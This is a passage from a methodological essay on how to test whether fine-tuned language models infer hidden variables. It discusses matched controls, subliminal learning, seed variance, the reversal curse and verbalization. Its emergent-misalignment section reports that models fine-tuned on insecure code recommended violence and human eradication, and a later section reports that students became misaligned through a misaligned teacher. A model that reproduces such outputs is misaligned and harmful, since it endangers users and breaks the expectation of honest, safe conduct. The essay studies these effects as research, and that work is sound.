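Researchers have used matched controls most heavily to study emergent misalignment. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with security vulnerabilities without disclosing them to the user. They then asked it questions unrelated to programming. Some of its answers recommended violence as a way to make quick money or called for the eradication of humanity, although the training data contained no such statements. About 20 percent of the answers were misaligned on eight questions picked because they brought out interesting behavior, compared with 6 percent on 48 questions fixed in advance.

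Here z would be something like the character or intentions of the assistant that wrote the code. The experimenters tried to remove it with two controls. One used secure code, and the other used the same kind of insecure code but had the user explicitly request it for teaching. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that neither control produced the effect. Of the datasets that Betley and colleagues tried, only insecure code and "evil numbers", number sequences written by a model told to be malicious, led to broad misalignment.

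The teaching control is more informative. It keeps the vulnerable code and changes only the reason for writing it, so vulnerable code alone can't be the cause. This fits the idea that the model infers a character, since a conscientious programmer might well write insecure code for a class. A simpler explanation may be that asking for insecure code makes such code more likely even before training, so the loss starts lower and training changes the model less. The request also changes the prompts and perhaps their distance from the test questions, which *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* uses to predict the spread. Comparing training losses could test the lower-loss explanation.

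The secure-code control is weak because it differs from the insecure set in what users ask for as well as in how the assistant replies. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* reports that the secure set shares less than 5 percent of its prompts with the insecure set. The paper also introduces EMERGE, a benchmark that measures eight kinds of harmful behavior separately, and applies it to models trained on 13 datasets that induce misalignment. Insecure code, the first of these datasets, is the only one without a tightly matched control that has the same prompts and harmless replies. Models trained on the matched controls for the other twelve showed almost no increase in misalignment, so neither the prompts nor fine-tuning in general can explain the effect for those datasets.

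Even when the prompts are matched, the replies can differ in ways other than harmfulness. In *An Emergent Mirage*, the safe and risky answers addressed the same financial questions, but the safe ones, written by GPT-4o, were much longer. This difference in length largely caused the apparent rapid realignment.

Betley and colleagues later varied the speaker labels rather than the whole prompt. They fine-tuned base models, which have had no chat training, on dialogues containing secure or insecure code, with the speakers labelled either "User" and "Assistant" or "User_1" and "User_2". The table shows the probability of a misaligned answer.

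| Speakers in training | Secure code | Insecure code |
|---|---|---|
| User_1 and User_2 | 1.6% | 5.6% |
| User and Assistant | 2.6% | 58.2% |

Insecure code raised the rate by 4 points with the neutral labels and by almost 56 points when it was presented as an assistant's work. This result can't distinguish a model that had learned something about the assistant's character from one whose new behavior spread mainly to prompts that contain the word "Assistant", because both would behave this way.

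Even fine-tuning on secure code can make a model somewhat less safe. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) therefore defines emergent misalignment as the misalignment of the model trained on insecure code minus that of the model trained on secure code. This definition is sensible, but any flaw in the secure-code control also affects the measured difference.

### Reversing a shortcut

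When researchers suspect a particular shortcut, they can leave it in the training data and reverse its link to the right answer at test time. A model that uses the shortcut will then make predictable mistakes.

Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, give a formal version. Each text has a label Y, some content that depends on the label, and a shortcut feature S. Training and test data differ only in P(S | Y), the frequency of the shortcut for each label. If the model has learned the training distribution exactly, and the shortcut is independent of the content once the label is known, then for a label of 0 or 1

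log-odds of Y = 1 given the text = log-odds given the content alone + λ(s),

where λ(s) = ln [P(s | Y = 1) / P(s | Y = 0)].

Suppose a model judges from short biographies whether someone is a nurse, and "she" occurs in 80 percent of the nurses' biographies and 20 percent of the others. Then λ, the log of the ratio between a pronoun's rates in the two groups, is 1.39 for "she" and −1.39 for "he". If the rest of a biography leaves the odds even, the model gives an 80 percent chance of a nurse with "she" and 20 percent with "he". Editing only the pronoun shifts the log-odds by 2.77, which measures the strength of the shortcut. If most nurses in the test set are men, the model will be wrong about most of the biographies in which the rest of the text doesn't show whether the person is a nurse.

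A drop in accuracy after the reversal isn't enough to show that the model relied on the planted signal, because it might be failing on unfamiliar data. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* therefore also reports a shortcut rate, the share of test questions on which the model gives the answer that the signal implies. The models were small networks trained from scratch on arithmetic with answers from 0 to 9. When a model could copy an intermediate value, its accuracy after the reversal was 7 percent, which could have come from guessing, but 93 percent of its answers matched the copied value. Across six kinds of planted signal, the shortcut rate ranged from 70 to 99 percent.

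For City 50337, the reversal has to happen in the training data, because a question about the city's food contains only the code and no clue to reverse. To test the shortcut based on missing names, researchers could keep the distances from Paris but leave out the cities around Tokyo. They could then mention Brussels and Madrid alongside the code in sentences without distances, for example that both places are in the company's database. The missing names would then suggest Japan, while the distances would still suggest France. A model that answered with a Japanese dish would be relying on the missing names.

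### Subliminal learning

All of these controls assume that researchers can tell what the training data contain. Alex Cloud and colleagues (2025) described a case where researchers can't, which they called subliminal learning. In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) repeated the basic experiment. They told a teacher model that it loved a certain animal and had it continue lists of random numbers. They removed any reply that was not a plain list of numbers and fine-tuned a student, a fresh copy of the same model without the instruction, on 10,000 of the rest. The student tended to name that animal as its favorite more often than a control student trained on numbers from an uninstructed teacher.

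The effect can be very large, but it is uneven. In a test with politicians instead of animals, one student based on Qwen2.5-7B named Donald Trump in 78 percent of its replies, compared with 0.06 percent for the control student. Some students named the teacher's animal less often than the control did, and students based on Ministral 8B hardly changed.

A simple classifier could barely distinguish number lists written by a teacher model that preferred pandas from control lists. It scored 0.53, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If the student had acquired harmful traits from such lists, an observer might easily have concluded that it had inferred a malicious author from subtle evidence.

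A simplified version of Cloud and colleagues' theory shows how this can happen without any inference about pandas. Let Δ be the small change in weights that gave the teacher its preference. The student starts from the weights the teacher had before that change. On any input, the outputs of teacher and student differ by about JΔ, where the matrix J records how the outputs respond to each weight. One step of gradient descent on half the squared difference changes the student's weights by

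εJᵀJΔ,

and the inner product of this step with Δ is ε|JΔ|², which is never negative. So imitating the teacher on any subject moves the student toward the teacher's weights, or at worst sideways. If the student starts from different weights, the argument no longer holds.

Two of Cloud and colleagues' original conditions test this account. Shuffling the numbers removed most of the effect, and the effect did not pass between models trained from different starting weights. If the data carried information that any model could extract, models with different starting weights should have learned it too. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, have since found exceptions to both results.

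In addition to shuffling, they counted how often each number came first in the teacher's lists, then replaced every number in an untuned model's lists with a random draw from those frequencies. The new lists had no sequence left to learn, but they still transmitted 40 to 92 percent of the original effect in small Pythia models and 5 to 36 percent in OLMo models. The scrambled-distance control also preserves how often each number occurs. If those frequencies carry the effect, the control will show it too, and researchers could wrongly conclude that the original data contained nothing else of importance.

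Tang and colleagues also found transfer between different base models, though much weaker. When the teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97 percent of students had a stronger preference than any control student, and the typical increase among them was 35 percentage points. When the two models differed in both starting weights and the order of their pretraining data, 19 percent of students exceeded every control, typically by less than one point. A large drop when the base model changes is therefore a sign of subliminal transfer, but a small remaining effect does not prove that the content carried information.

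Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, provide more evidence that meaning is not involved. When they added random noise to the weights of both teacher and student, transfer increased by a factor of 1.9 in Gemma and 1.3 in Llama.

A student model can become misaligned without training on text written by a misaligned teacher. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) had students write their own replies to harmless prompts while a misaligned teacher only scored the words they chose, and the students still became misaligned. When the teacher stayed the same, changing the prompts and texts changed how much misalignment the student picked up. The teacher determined which tasks showed the strongest misalignment.

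When a language model writes the training data, the same model should write the control data, and both sets should be filtered the same way. Otherwise the two sets may differ in traits that nobody can see. This problem doesn't arise for the distances in Locations or the outputs in Functions, because a program generated them. The risky financial advice in *An Emergent Mirage* is a moderate concern, because GPT-4o wrote the safe answers and another model may have written the risky ones. The concern is only moderate because the student was a Qwen model, so any subliminal transfer had to cross model families.

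Controls should also vary the system prompt, the standing instruction before a conversation, at test time. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) reports that subliminal learning in Qwen weakened or vanished when the system prompt differed between fine-tuning and testing. *Connecting the Dots* used the same system prompt for both. The researchers could have reworded it for testing, but removing it would also have removed the information that City 50337 is a real city.

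### Runs as the unit of replication

Each Locations run answered 600 multiple-choice prompts about countries. These answers are not 600 independent tests of whether fine-tuning teaches a model the hidden city, because the same weights produced all of them. If fine-tuning happened to teach the model the wrong city in that run, many answers would be wrong together.

With R runs and m questions per run, the variance of the average score is roughly

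σ²_run / R + σ²_question / (Rm),

where σ_run is the spread between runs and σ_question the spread between questions within a run. More questions shrink only the second term. If runs typically differ by 4.4 percentage points, the average from a single run has an uncertainty of at least 4.4 points even after a million questions. Ten runs bring it down to about 1.4.

Repeated fine-tuning runs on the same data can produce noticeably different scores. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports three training runs that differed only in random seed. Two scored near 76 and one scored 68.7, a standard deviation of 4.4 points. The gap of about 7 points was larger than the effect of any change to the data or training method in the study. The paper estimates that detecting its largest effect, 6.3 points, would take about 11 runs per condition, and that detecting an effect of 3.2 points would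 take about 40. Three runs give only a rough idea of the spread, though, and some outcomes hardly varied, since all three models reasoned entirely in Greek, as intended. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports harmfulness scores from 0.73 to 0.82 across five runs of a small Llama model on the same harmless data.

The seed can affect whether an effect seems to exist. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models on secure and insecure code with two seeds each. Two models showed significant emergent misalignment with both seeds, and three showed it with only one. For Llama 3.1 70B, the difference between insecure and secure training was 0.99 points on a ten-point scale with one seed and 2.06 with the other, and only the second was significant. A study with a single seed could have found either a significant or a nonsignificant difference for this model.

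EMERGE covers 104 combinations of model and dataset but uses only one seed for each, and its confidence intervals reflect only the choice of test questions. The paper acknowledges this, but it goes too far in arguing that giving each control the same seed as its harmful counterpart rules out training randomness as the source of a difference. A shared seed gives both runs the same starting point and data order. But their weights diverge as soon as the replies differ, and chance can then affect each run differently, so a matched pair is still one observation.

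Training data and invented names need to vary as well as seeds. Van der Weijden and colleagues used five seeds for each trait but trained all five students on the same 10,000 lists of numbers. If that sample was unusual, its peculiarities affected all five students. Invented names can cause the same problem. A random five-digit code might be 75001, which is a postal code in central Paris, and a model could connect the code to Paris without using any distances. Repeating the training with new seeds would not reveal this mistake, but using new codes would.

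For Locations, the researchers trained GPT-3.5 ten times, changing the codes, the known cities and the phrasings each time. They calculated error bars from the differences between runs. But all ten runs used the same five hidden cities, so the results provide little evidence about how well the method works for others. The earlier failure with Ankara suggests that the choice of cities matters.

The scrambled-distance control would pair each of the ten runs with a second run that uses the same codes, known cities and phrasings. The analysis would then use the difference in score within each of the ten pairs. If the hidden city made no difference, the run on the original data would score higher in all ten pairs only about once in a thousand experiments.

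## Questions in formats absent from training

Besides using matched controls, which change the training data and keep the questions, researchers can keep the fine-tuned model as it is and ask about z in formats that never occurred in training. A rule that turns distance prompts into numbers doesn't help with a question about food, but a model that represents City 50337 as Paris can answer questions about food, elections or museums, as long as it can connect Paris to the answer.

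### Five kinds of new question

The table lists kinds of new questions, starting with those closest to the training task, and gives one way a model might answer each kind correctly without inferring z. The examples are illustrations, and not all come from experiments.

| Format | Locations | Functions | What could pass without z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | How many kilometers separate Sydney and City 50337? | Store f(19) in a variable, then print it | Memorized answers |
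| New input | Distance to a city left out of training | f(150), when training stopped at 98 | Copying the answer for a similar input |
| Inverse question | Which of five codes is in France? | Which n gives f(n) = 6? | A separate memory for the reverse direction |
| Combination with another latent | Do two codes share a language? | f(g(5)) | A guess, if few results are likely |
| Outside knowledge | A common food in City 50337 | A Python definition of f | Word association |

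Distance from training is not the same as difficulty. For some models, a change of punctuation is enough to make a learned fact unavailable.

A question that reverses a trained fact must also reverse it validly. "City 50337 is in France" implies that France contains City 50337, but not that France is City 50337. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) warns that a test which only swaps the two names may reward a model for invalid reversals. Some inverse questions also have many right answers. If f gives the remainder after division by 2, 99 of the trained inputs produce a 1, and a fair test has to accept any of them.

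### Distances and dishes

In the Locations experiment in *Connecting the Dots*, ten GPT-3.5 models, each trained on 25,225 examples, were off by an average of 283 kilometers for distant cities that were absent from the training data. GPT-4 was off by about 180 kilometers.

This accuracy is weaker evidence than it seems, because a model could reach it by copying from neighboring cities, without having located anything. Such a model would give each new city the distance it learned for the nearest city in its training data. If that neighbor is 400 kilometers away in a random direction, the median error is about 400 × cos 45°, or 283 kilometers. (The exact match with the reported error is a coincidence.) With 500 training cities spread over the world's countries, many new cities would have a neighbor that close.

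The models did worse on cities within 2,000 kilometers of the hidden one. The researchers attribute this to the models' trouble giving distances unlike those in training. The training data left out known cities within that range, so even with a random error of up to 200 kilometers, no distance in it was below 1,800 kilometers (1,100 miles). A model could learn never to give a smaller number and still represent the hidden city as Paris. But a model that copied from neighboring cities would also fail, because a city like Brussels has no neighbor in the training data to copy from. The result counts only slightly against inference.

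Two further tests could separate these explanations. The simpler one is to ask the fine-tuned model how far Paris is from Brussels, using the real names. If it again gives a number far above the true 260 kilometers, the problem is in how it reports distances, and its wrong answers are little evidence about whether it has located City 50337. The other test is to add a sixth code to the training data, say for Delhi, along with its distances to nearby cities. The model would then have been trained to give short distances too, and if it had located City 50337, it should place it near Brussels.

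Questions about food provide better evidence because models can't answer them by copying a distance. The researchers had GPT-4 list common foods for each country and kept those whose country GPT-3.5 could identify. This filter means that ignorance about food explains less of any shortfall from a perfect score than it otherwise might. When the wrong options came from neighboring countries, the fine-tuned models put 57 percent of their probability on the right food, compared with 20 percent for guessing evenly among the five options.

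The wrong options affect whether a model can answer the question by a shortcut. An easier version offered pepper soup, beijinho, macarons, hamburgers and gyoza. A model could pick the macarons from only a vague link between the code and western Europe, which it could learn from the cities missing from the training examples. In the harder version, the other dishes come from Britain, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Germany, whose cities are missing too. To choose the French dish, a model would have to find the middle of the area with missing cities, which is close to inferring the city.

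### The reversal curse

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found in *The Reversal Curse* that language models fine-tuned on a fact such as "Uriah Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies*" often can't say who composed *Abyssal Melodies*, though anyone who learned the fact could. They invented facts about fictitious celebrities and trained GPT-3 on 30 wordings of each. When the description came before the name in training, the largest model could name the person from the description 96.7 percent of the time, but could give the description from the name only 0.1 percent of the time. When the name came first, it scored 50 percent in the trained direction and zero in reverse, where it gave the right name no higher probability than a random one. More wordings, larger models and a bigger dataset did not help. Models could reverse a fact when it was in the prompt.

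The training loss suggests why. A sentence that puts A before B rewards the model for predicting B from A, and nothing in it rewards predicting A from B. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, analyze this in a transformer with a single layer. A toy version of their argument needs only four weights:

| | Question about Alice | Question about Bob |
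|---|---|---|
| Answer "Alice" | a | x |
| Answer "Bob" | 1 | b |

Training on "Alice's husband is Bob" sets the lower left weight of a two-by-two table to 1. The model would need the upper right weight, x, to name Bob's wife. Among the tables that fit the data, gradient descent in this model tends toward the one with the smallest nuclear norm, a measure of size. Minimizing it favors tables with few independent patterns. With no other data, the remaining weights, a and b, stay at 0 and the norm is 1 + |x|. This is smallest at x = 0, so the model learns nothing about Bob's wife.

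Now add statements such as "The name of Alice is Alice", which contain no information about the marriage. They set a and b to 1, and the norm becomes

√(3 + x² + 2|1 − x|).

This is 2.24 at x = 0 but only 2 at x = 1, so the smallest table now includes the reverse fact. In Ma and colleagues' experiments, statements of this kind raised a one-billion-parameter model's success on reversals from near zero to up to 50 percent. Failing an inverse question is poor evidence that a model has not learned the fact, because a few empty statements in the training data can change the result.

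Passing a test in a new format can also mislead. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) studied training methods that hide some words of a sentence and have the model restore them. With one such method, Gemma 3 4B answered 45 percent of reversed questions about fictitious celebrities, compared with almost none after ordinary fine-tuning. But when the researchers never hid the name that the reversed question asked for, the score fell to zero. The model had succeeded because its training included the reverse prediction. Its internal representations of the two directions of a fact were far apart, as if it had stored them separately. Researchers who use an inverse question as a held-out format should therefore check that the training loss never rewarded the reverse prediction. The loss in *Connecting the Dots* did not reward it, because only the assistant's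 replies counted toward the loss.

### Inverting a function

In the Functions task, ten GPT-3.5 models were each trained on 96,000 examples covering 19 functions. About half of the examples gave one function's output for one input. There were only 198 possible inputs, so almost every input occurred with every function, and a model could give the correct value for f(19) from memory alone. Inverse questions are more demanding because the models had only been trained to predict outputs from inputs. One prompt stated that a function's output was −76 and asked for a possible input (−75, since the function subtracts 1). The models beat the baseline on such questions.

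*Connecting the Dots* offers two reasons why the reversal curse may not apply here. The functions are simple rules instead of arbitrary links between new names, and the model had already learned to invert such rules in pretraining. The prompt supports this because it contains the function's name. The model can recall the rule from the name, as in training, and reverse only the arithmetic by adding 1 to −76. A model that had stored only separate input-output pairs would have to recall −75 from −76, which the reversal curse makes difficult, so success at inversion is good evidence that the model did not just memorize pairs.

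A second version of the task strengthens this evidence. It used 20 functions that add or subtract constants of up to about a thousand, with inputs from −1,999 to 1,998. There are nearly 80,000 combinations of function and input, but there were only about 48,000 single-function examples. More than half of the combinations would never have appeared in those examples, yet the models could invert functions such as x + 883.

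In a true reversal, the model would have to go from a rule to its name. The researchers asked which name stood for a given rule and, in Locations, which code was in France, but both questions listed five options. A model can answer such a question in the trained direction by considering each option in turn.

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026), a study of 13 models and 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, also shows this weakness of multiple choice. Without written reasoning, GPT-5 could recall 82.9 percent of the facts it had stored when the question followed the order of the original text, and 74 percent when the question reversed it. Nearly all the models showed such a gap. When the models could choose from a list of answers, reversed questions were no harder for any of them and easier for nine.

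### Combining two functions

Composition and addition were much harder for the models. The researchers asked for values such as f(g(5)) and f(12) − g(7), using functions that had appeared only one at a time in training. Scores exceeded the baselines by just 6 percent for composition and 20 percent for addition and subtraction, even though the test inputs were small, from −15 to 14.

These questions were only partly new, because about half of the training examples had combined a separate set of eight functions in the same way. The result shows that the model has a weak ability to use what it learned about one function in a format it had practiced with other functions.

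Composition may be harder because the model has to finish g(5) before it can start on f when it computes f(g(5)) without writing anything down, whereas it can compute both terms of a sum in parallel and then add them. The low scores may therefore reflect the limits of a single forward pass more than what the model inferred about each function. Researchers could test this by asking the same model to compose two functions that the prompt defines explicitly. If it fails there as well, its failure with the trained functions is weak evidence against latent inference.

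### Learning from the prompt and from fine-tuning

Lampinen and colleagues, who usually found prompting more effective than fine-tuning, tested Gemini 1.5 Flash on the celebrity facts of Berglund and colleagues using both methods. With the whole dataset in the prompt, the model was nearly perfect on reversed questions. After fine-tuning, it scored close to zero because it always chose names that had been answers during training, whatever the question described, a clear example of behavior tied to the training format.

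Their largest test covered 110 categories of animals and objects, and it used invented words for every noun, verb and adjective so that a model could not answer from pretraining. The training documents might state, in these invented words, that birds include eagles and that eagles have wings. The researchers then tested rewordings, reversals and deductions that combine two facts. The hardest questions were about categories for which the training data stated only the larger category they belonged to. The wrong options were words that had the same relation to some other category, so a model could not succeed by picking any word that fit the sentence.

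The fine-tuned model did better than chance on reversals in this richer set. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that other statements may have helped. If the training data also include the statement that eagles have wings, a model can link eagles to birds without reversing the original sentence. A dataset about a hidden variable may allow many such indirect links, so its designers need to check which facts besides z could support each answer.

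Putting the facts in the prompt brought almost no improvement on the categories with a single known fact. On some tests, including deductions from two facts, a smaller model, Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, did better after fine-tuning than with the facts in its prompt. These results come from one model family and concern stated facts, which may carry over to new questions differently from inferred ones.

In *Out-of-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Shaki, La Malfa and colleagues (2025) added new symbols to a model's vocabulary and trained only the vectors for those symbols, using statements such as a < b and b < c. This left the model little room to learn a habit tied to a prompt template. Whatever it learned about a symbol had to be in that symbol's vector, which the model uses in every question about it. The models mostly beat chance on relations they had not trained on, such as a < c.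 For equality, where a = b implies b = a, Llama 3 8B scored 0.75 on such reversals in the setting with the least information. But the right answer emerged only over several phrasings, and the replies to individual questions were inconsistent.

### Stored but out of reach

When a model fails on a new format, it may have learned the fact poorly, or it may be unable to retrieve it from that kind of question. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) separated these possibilities using two copies of a small model, Pythia-410M. One copy was first trained on invented countries and capitals written only as statements, such as "The capital of A is B." The other was trained on the same pairs in five forms, including questions and dialogues. Both were then trained the same way on a new set of countries, written only as statements.

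The table shows how often each copy produced the right capital for the new countries. Only the first form appeared in either copy's training.

| Prompt | Statements only at first | Five forms at first |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of X is | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| The city that is the capital of X is | 89.5% | 80.1% |
| The capital of X: | 2.4% | 99.3% |
| - Capital of X: | 0.0% | 97.7% |
| X capital: | 0.0% | 22.7% |

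Both copies had learned the capitals about equally well, as the first row shows, but the first could not produce any of them from a list prompt. Earlier practice with the list form fixed this, even when it used false capitals or concerned currencies, whereas four times as much training on the new countries did not help. The skill of answering in a certain form was therefore largely independent of the facts. Jang and colleagues then took the first copy's internal state just before the answer to a list prompt and replaced it with the state from the corresponding statement. The copy's score rose from 0 to 96 percent without further training, which shows that it had already learned the capitals.

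Accuracy depended on how many of the last words before the answer matched the training sentence, and similarity of meaning predicted it poorly. Across sixteen prompt formats, accuracy rose from 2 percent with one matching word to 97 percent with four. A researcher could therefore have tested only prompts ending in "is" and concluded that the knowledge was general, or tested only prompts ending in a colon and concluded that the model had memorized a sentence.

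Large chat models have been trained on many more question formats. Calderon and colleagues found no significant effect of wording in any of 104 comparisons, and in Jang and colleagues' own tests, the larger Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 60 percent on the list form before they intervened. But Calderon and colleagues tested facts from pretraining, where the same fact may appear in many wordings. A narrow fine-tuning set lacks that variety, so wording is a reasonable concern even with current models.

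Models still have trouble with rare facts and with questions that reverse the direction in which a fact was stated. The strongest models that Calderon and colleagues tested, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, could reproduce 95 to 98 percent of the facts when given the passage that led up to each one. But without written reasoning, they could not reliably answer questions about a quarter to a third of them. When models such as these reasoned before answering, they recalled 40 to 65 percent of the stored facts they had failed to recall directly. Reasoning also narrowed GPT-5's gap between the two directions from 9 points to 2.

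This remedy creates a new problem for tests of latent inference. A model that reasons in writing could recall a few distances, work out the city and only then name a dish, so its answer would not show that it had inferred the city during training. *Connecting the Dots* avoided this problem by testing without written reasoning. Its tests may therefore have missed knowledge that the models had but could not use without reasoning in writing.

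The base model also matters. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) describes fine-tuning successive pretraining checkpoints of a model and testing whether each could name a hidden function or city. The results varied between checkpoints. The paper conjectures that the representations this generalization depends on may suddenly break or recover during pretraining. If so, a failure may mean only that the base model had no usable representation of cities or functions at that checkpoint.

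### Weighing a pass and a failure

Let r be the probability that a model passes a test if it has inferred z, and s the probability that it passes by a shortcut if it has not. By Bayes' rule, a pass multiplies the odds that the model inferred z by r/s, and a failure multiplies them by (1 − r)/(1 − s). If r is 60 percent and s is 20 percent, a pass triples the odds and a failure halves them. If r is close to zero, as it was for the list form in Jang and colleagues' first model, a failure gives almost no evidence about whether the model inferred z.

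Researchers can estimate s by putting the same question to a model trained on scrambled distances. A high score would mean that pretraining associations or clues in the wording are enough to produce the answer. They can estimate r by adding another code to the training data and stating its identity outright, for example that City 61204 is Madrid. If the model still can't say what people eat in City 61204, the food question is too hard to show whether it has located City 50337. This estimate of r is approximate because a model may store an identity it read differently from one it inferred.

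Several formats together are more informative than one only if their errors are independent. A model that favors France for some unrelated reason will do well on questions about the country, the food and the language, so multiplying the three likelihood ratios would count the same bias three times. Including questions on which the suspected shortcut and z lead to different answers helps, such as a choice between two French cities when the shortcut points only to France.

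## Asking the model to state the hidden variable

The most direct test is to ask the model which city City 50337 is. A correct answer would be verbalization, a direct statement of z. In *Connecting the Dots*, every reply about this code in the training data was a distance or a compass direction, so training never rewarded the model for answering "Paris". A model that names the city anyway can't be repeating a memorized reply, and a model that answers with a number out of habit would fail.

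### Free answers, options and probabilities

Researchers can ask for z in free text, offer a list of options, or measure the probability that the model gives to the true value. Free text is the hardest of these for the model, which has to produce the value from among everything it could write. A list rules out most wrong answers in advance. If the model's beliefs carry over to the list unchanged, then

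P(Paris | options) = p(Paris) / Σ p(option),

where p is the probability of a city in free text and the sum runs over the listed cities. Suppose a model gives Paris only 10 percent in free text. If the other options are Shanghai, Lagos, Kinshasa and Istanbul, at 1 percent each, it will choose Paris 71 percent of the time. If they are London at 10 percent, Amsterdam at 8, Berlin at 7 and Luxembourg at 5, it will choose Paris only 25 percent of the time. *Connecting the Dots* used both of these lists. A third list contained only French cities, which is harder for a model that knows just the region but easy for one that prefers famous places.

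In a multiple-choice test, the options alone can reveal the answer. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small model to pick the right option without seeing the question. It scored 39 percent on MMLU, an exam benchmark with four options per question, and 83 percent on a two-option version of TruthfulQA. This model was trained to use such clues, so a model that also sees the question may rely on them less.

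Probabilities are the most sensitive measure, because the probability of Paris can rise from 1 to 5 percent while the model still prefers another city. But word association could also cause such a small rise. For answers longer than one token, the researchers estimated the probability by sampling 100 replies for each city. They excluded refusals, so a model that refused half the time and named Paris in 28 percent of all replies would score 56 percent.

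### Cities, functions and parities

When asked for the city's name in free text, GPT-3.5 scored 56 percent on average. Random guessing among the five hidden cities would score 20 percent. The models could tell London from Paris but had trouble telling Paris from a small French city. They may therefore have combined a rough location with a bias toward famous places, which is still a form of inference from the distances.

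In the Functions task, the models had to write a definition in Python, which the researchers checked by running it. The models could define most of the simple functions. They defined x − 1 correctly about 65 percent of the time but essentially never got x + 5 right, often writing x + 1, x + 2 or x + 3 instead. These replies show partial knowledge that an all-or-nothing score doesn't capture. The same knowledge would usually be enough to pick the right answer to a multiple-choice question. The four wrong options came at random from the other 18 functions, so they would include x + 14, the only other function that just adds a constant, 22 percent of the time.

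The models did poorly on affine functions, which multiply the input and then add a constant, such as 3x + 2. Too little training is unlikely to be the reason, because these functions were in the group that had extra training examples. In the version of the task with large constants, the models could define even x + 883.

This pattern could also arise if the model recalled examples only when asked. If it knows that a function adds a constant, it needs only one remembered example to find the constant, but an affine function requires two and would therefore be harder. The failure on x + 5 counts against this explanation, since one recalled example would have been enough there too.

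Parity Learning makes it harder to work out z from a single recalled example. In each run, four of the eight variables equaled 1 and four equaled 0. The researchers trained GPT-3.5 on whether 32,000 sums of four to six variables were odd or even, then asked it for one variable's value, either in a Python print statement or in plain English. The probability that the ten models gave the correct value averaged about 80 percent. A model that knew 60 percent of the values and guessed the rest would also average about 80 percent.

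Swapping 0 and 1 for every variable doesn't change the parity of a four- or six-variable sum, because an even number of terms change. About two thirds of the documents therefore fit the true values and their exact opposites equally well. A model can use these documents to work out which variables are equal, but it needs the five-variable sums to work out which ones are 1.

The model could also have memorized the training data. There are only 2,838 combinations of four to six variables drawn from eight, ignoring order, so each appeared about 11 times on average. But most of these memorized sums would not give the value of a single variable. The Python question is fairly close to the training data, because printing X2 resembles printing a sum with one term, and some five-variable sums reduce to one term. Answers to the plain English question are therefore better evidence of verbalization.

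The models could also use the values to divide by three, fill in a piece of text or choose between two branches of a program. For these tests, the researchers had to include a few worked examples with other variables in the prompt. After fine-tuning on thousands of replies of 0 or 1, the models tended to give those replies to every prompt, which could have hidden what they had learned if the examples had been left out.

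### A hidden variable without a name

In Mixture of Functions, no word in the training data stands for z. The five possible functions are x + 5, x − 1, 3x, x mod 2 and x/2 rounded down. The researchers trained two GPT-3.5 models and one GPT-4 model on each of the ten possible pairs of functions. Every run used 6,000 documents. Each document gave an instruction, such as "Compute the output for the given input," followed by three inputs and outputs for one function picked at random from the pair. None of the four training instructions mentioned a set of functions.

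A model can't know which function produced a document until it has seen an output. If the pair is x − 1 and 3x and the first input is 76, the best prediction is 50 percent for 75 and 50 percent for 228. After the first output, the other two follow with near certainty. The researchers scored predictions by

1 − ½ Σ |p(y) − p*(y)|,

where p is the model's distribution over outputs and p* the true one. A model that always answered 75 would score 0.5 on this first prediction. The fine-tuned models learned the training distribution almost perfectly.

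That result alone doesn't show that the models had identified the functions, because each input recurred so often in training that a model could have memorized two answers for it.

To ask about the pair, the researchers first showed the model a training prompt with three new inputs and a "redacted" mark in place of each output. They then listed all five functions and asked which ones they could have chosen. The question had three versions, with the options written as Python code, English descriptions, or classes such as "multiplication".

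GPT-3.5 did poorly on these questions but better than the baseline. Choosing a pair at random would succeed 10 percent of the time, and choosing any non-empty list at random about 3 percent. Counting only complete answers as correct hides partial success, since a model that always identified one function and guessed the other would be right only 25 percent of the time. Reporting the probability of each option separately would show whether the models typically identified one function, both or neither.

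The models also beat the baseline when asked how many functions there were, or what the largest or smallest possible output was for a given input. For example, if the two functions are x + 5 and x/2 rounded down, the largest possible output for an input of 19 is 24. Giving the largest or smallest output is closer to the training task than naming the functions is, because a model could do it by comparing two memorized outputs.

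### What the name contributes

A name could make verbalization easier in two ways. The model can associate what it learns with the name, and seeing the name in a question can help it recall what it learned. The name can also indicate what kind of thing z is. "City 50337" does this explicitly, and so does the instruction about the GPS company in every prompt.

Mixture of Functions differs from Functions in more than its lack of names, so its weak results are poor evidence that names matter a great deal. It has two hidden functions instead of one, a random choice between them, stricter scoring and far fewer training documents. Its test also includes a redacted training prompt, which helped the models and serves as a substitute for a name. *Connecting the Dots* acknowledges that the task still relies on the models associating information with a particular prompt format.

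A fairer experiment would vary the name and the number of functions separately. It would train some models on one function and others on a pair, each with and without an invented name, using the same number of documents. If the name matters, removing it should hurt performance even when there is only one function. For Locations, researchers could keep the code but replace "City" with a neutral word and drop the instruction about the GPS company. A model that then named Paris would also have inferred that z is a city, though the other city names in the data make that fairly easy.

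### Asking a chatbot who it is

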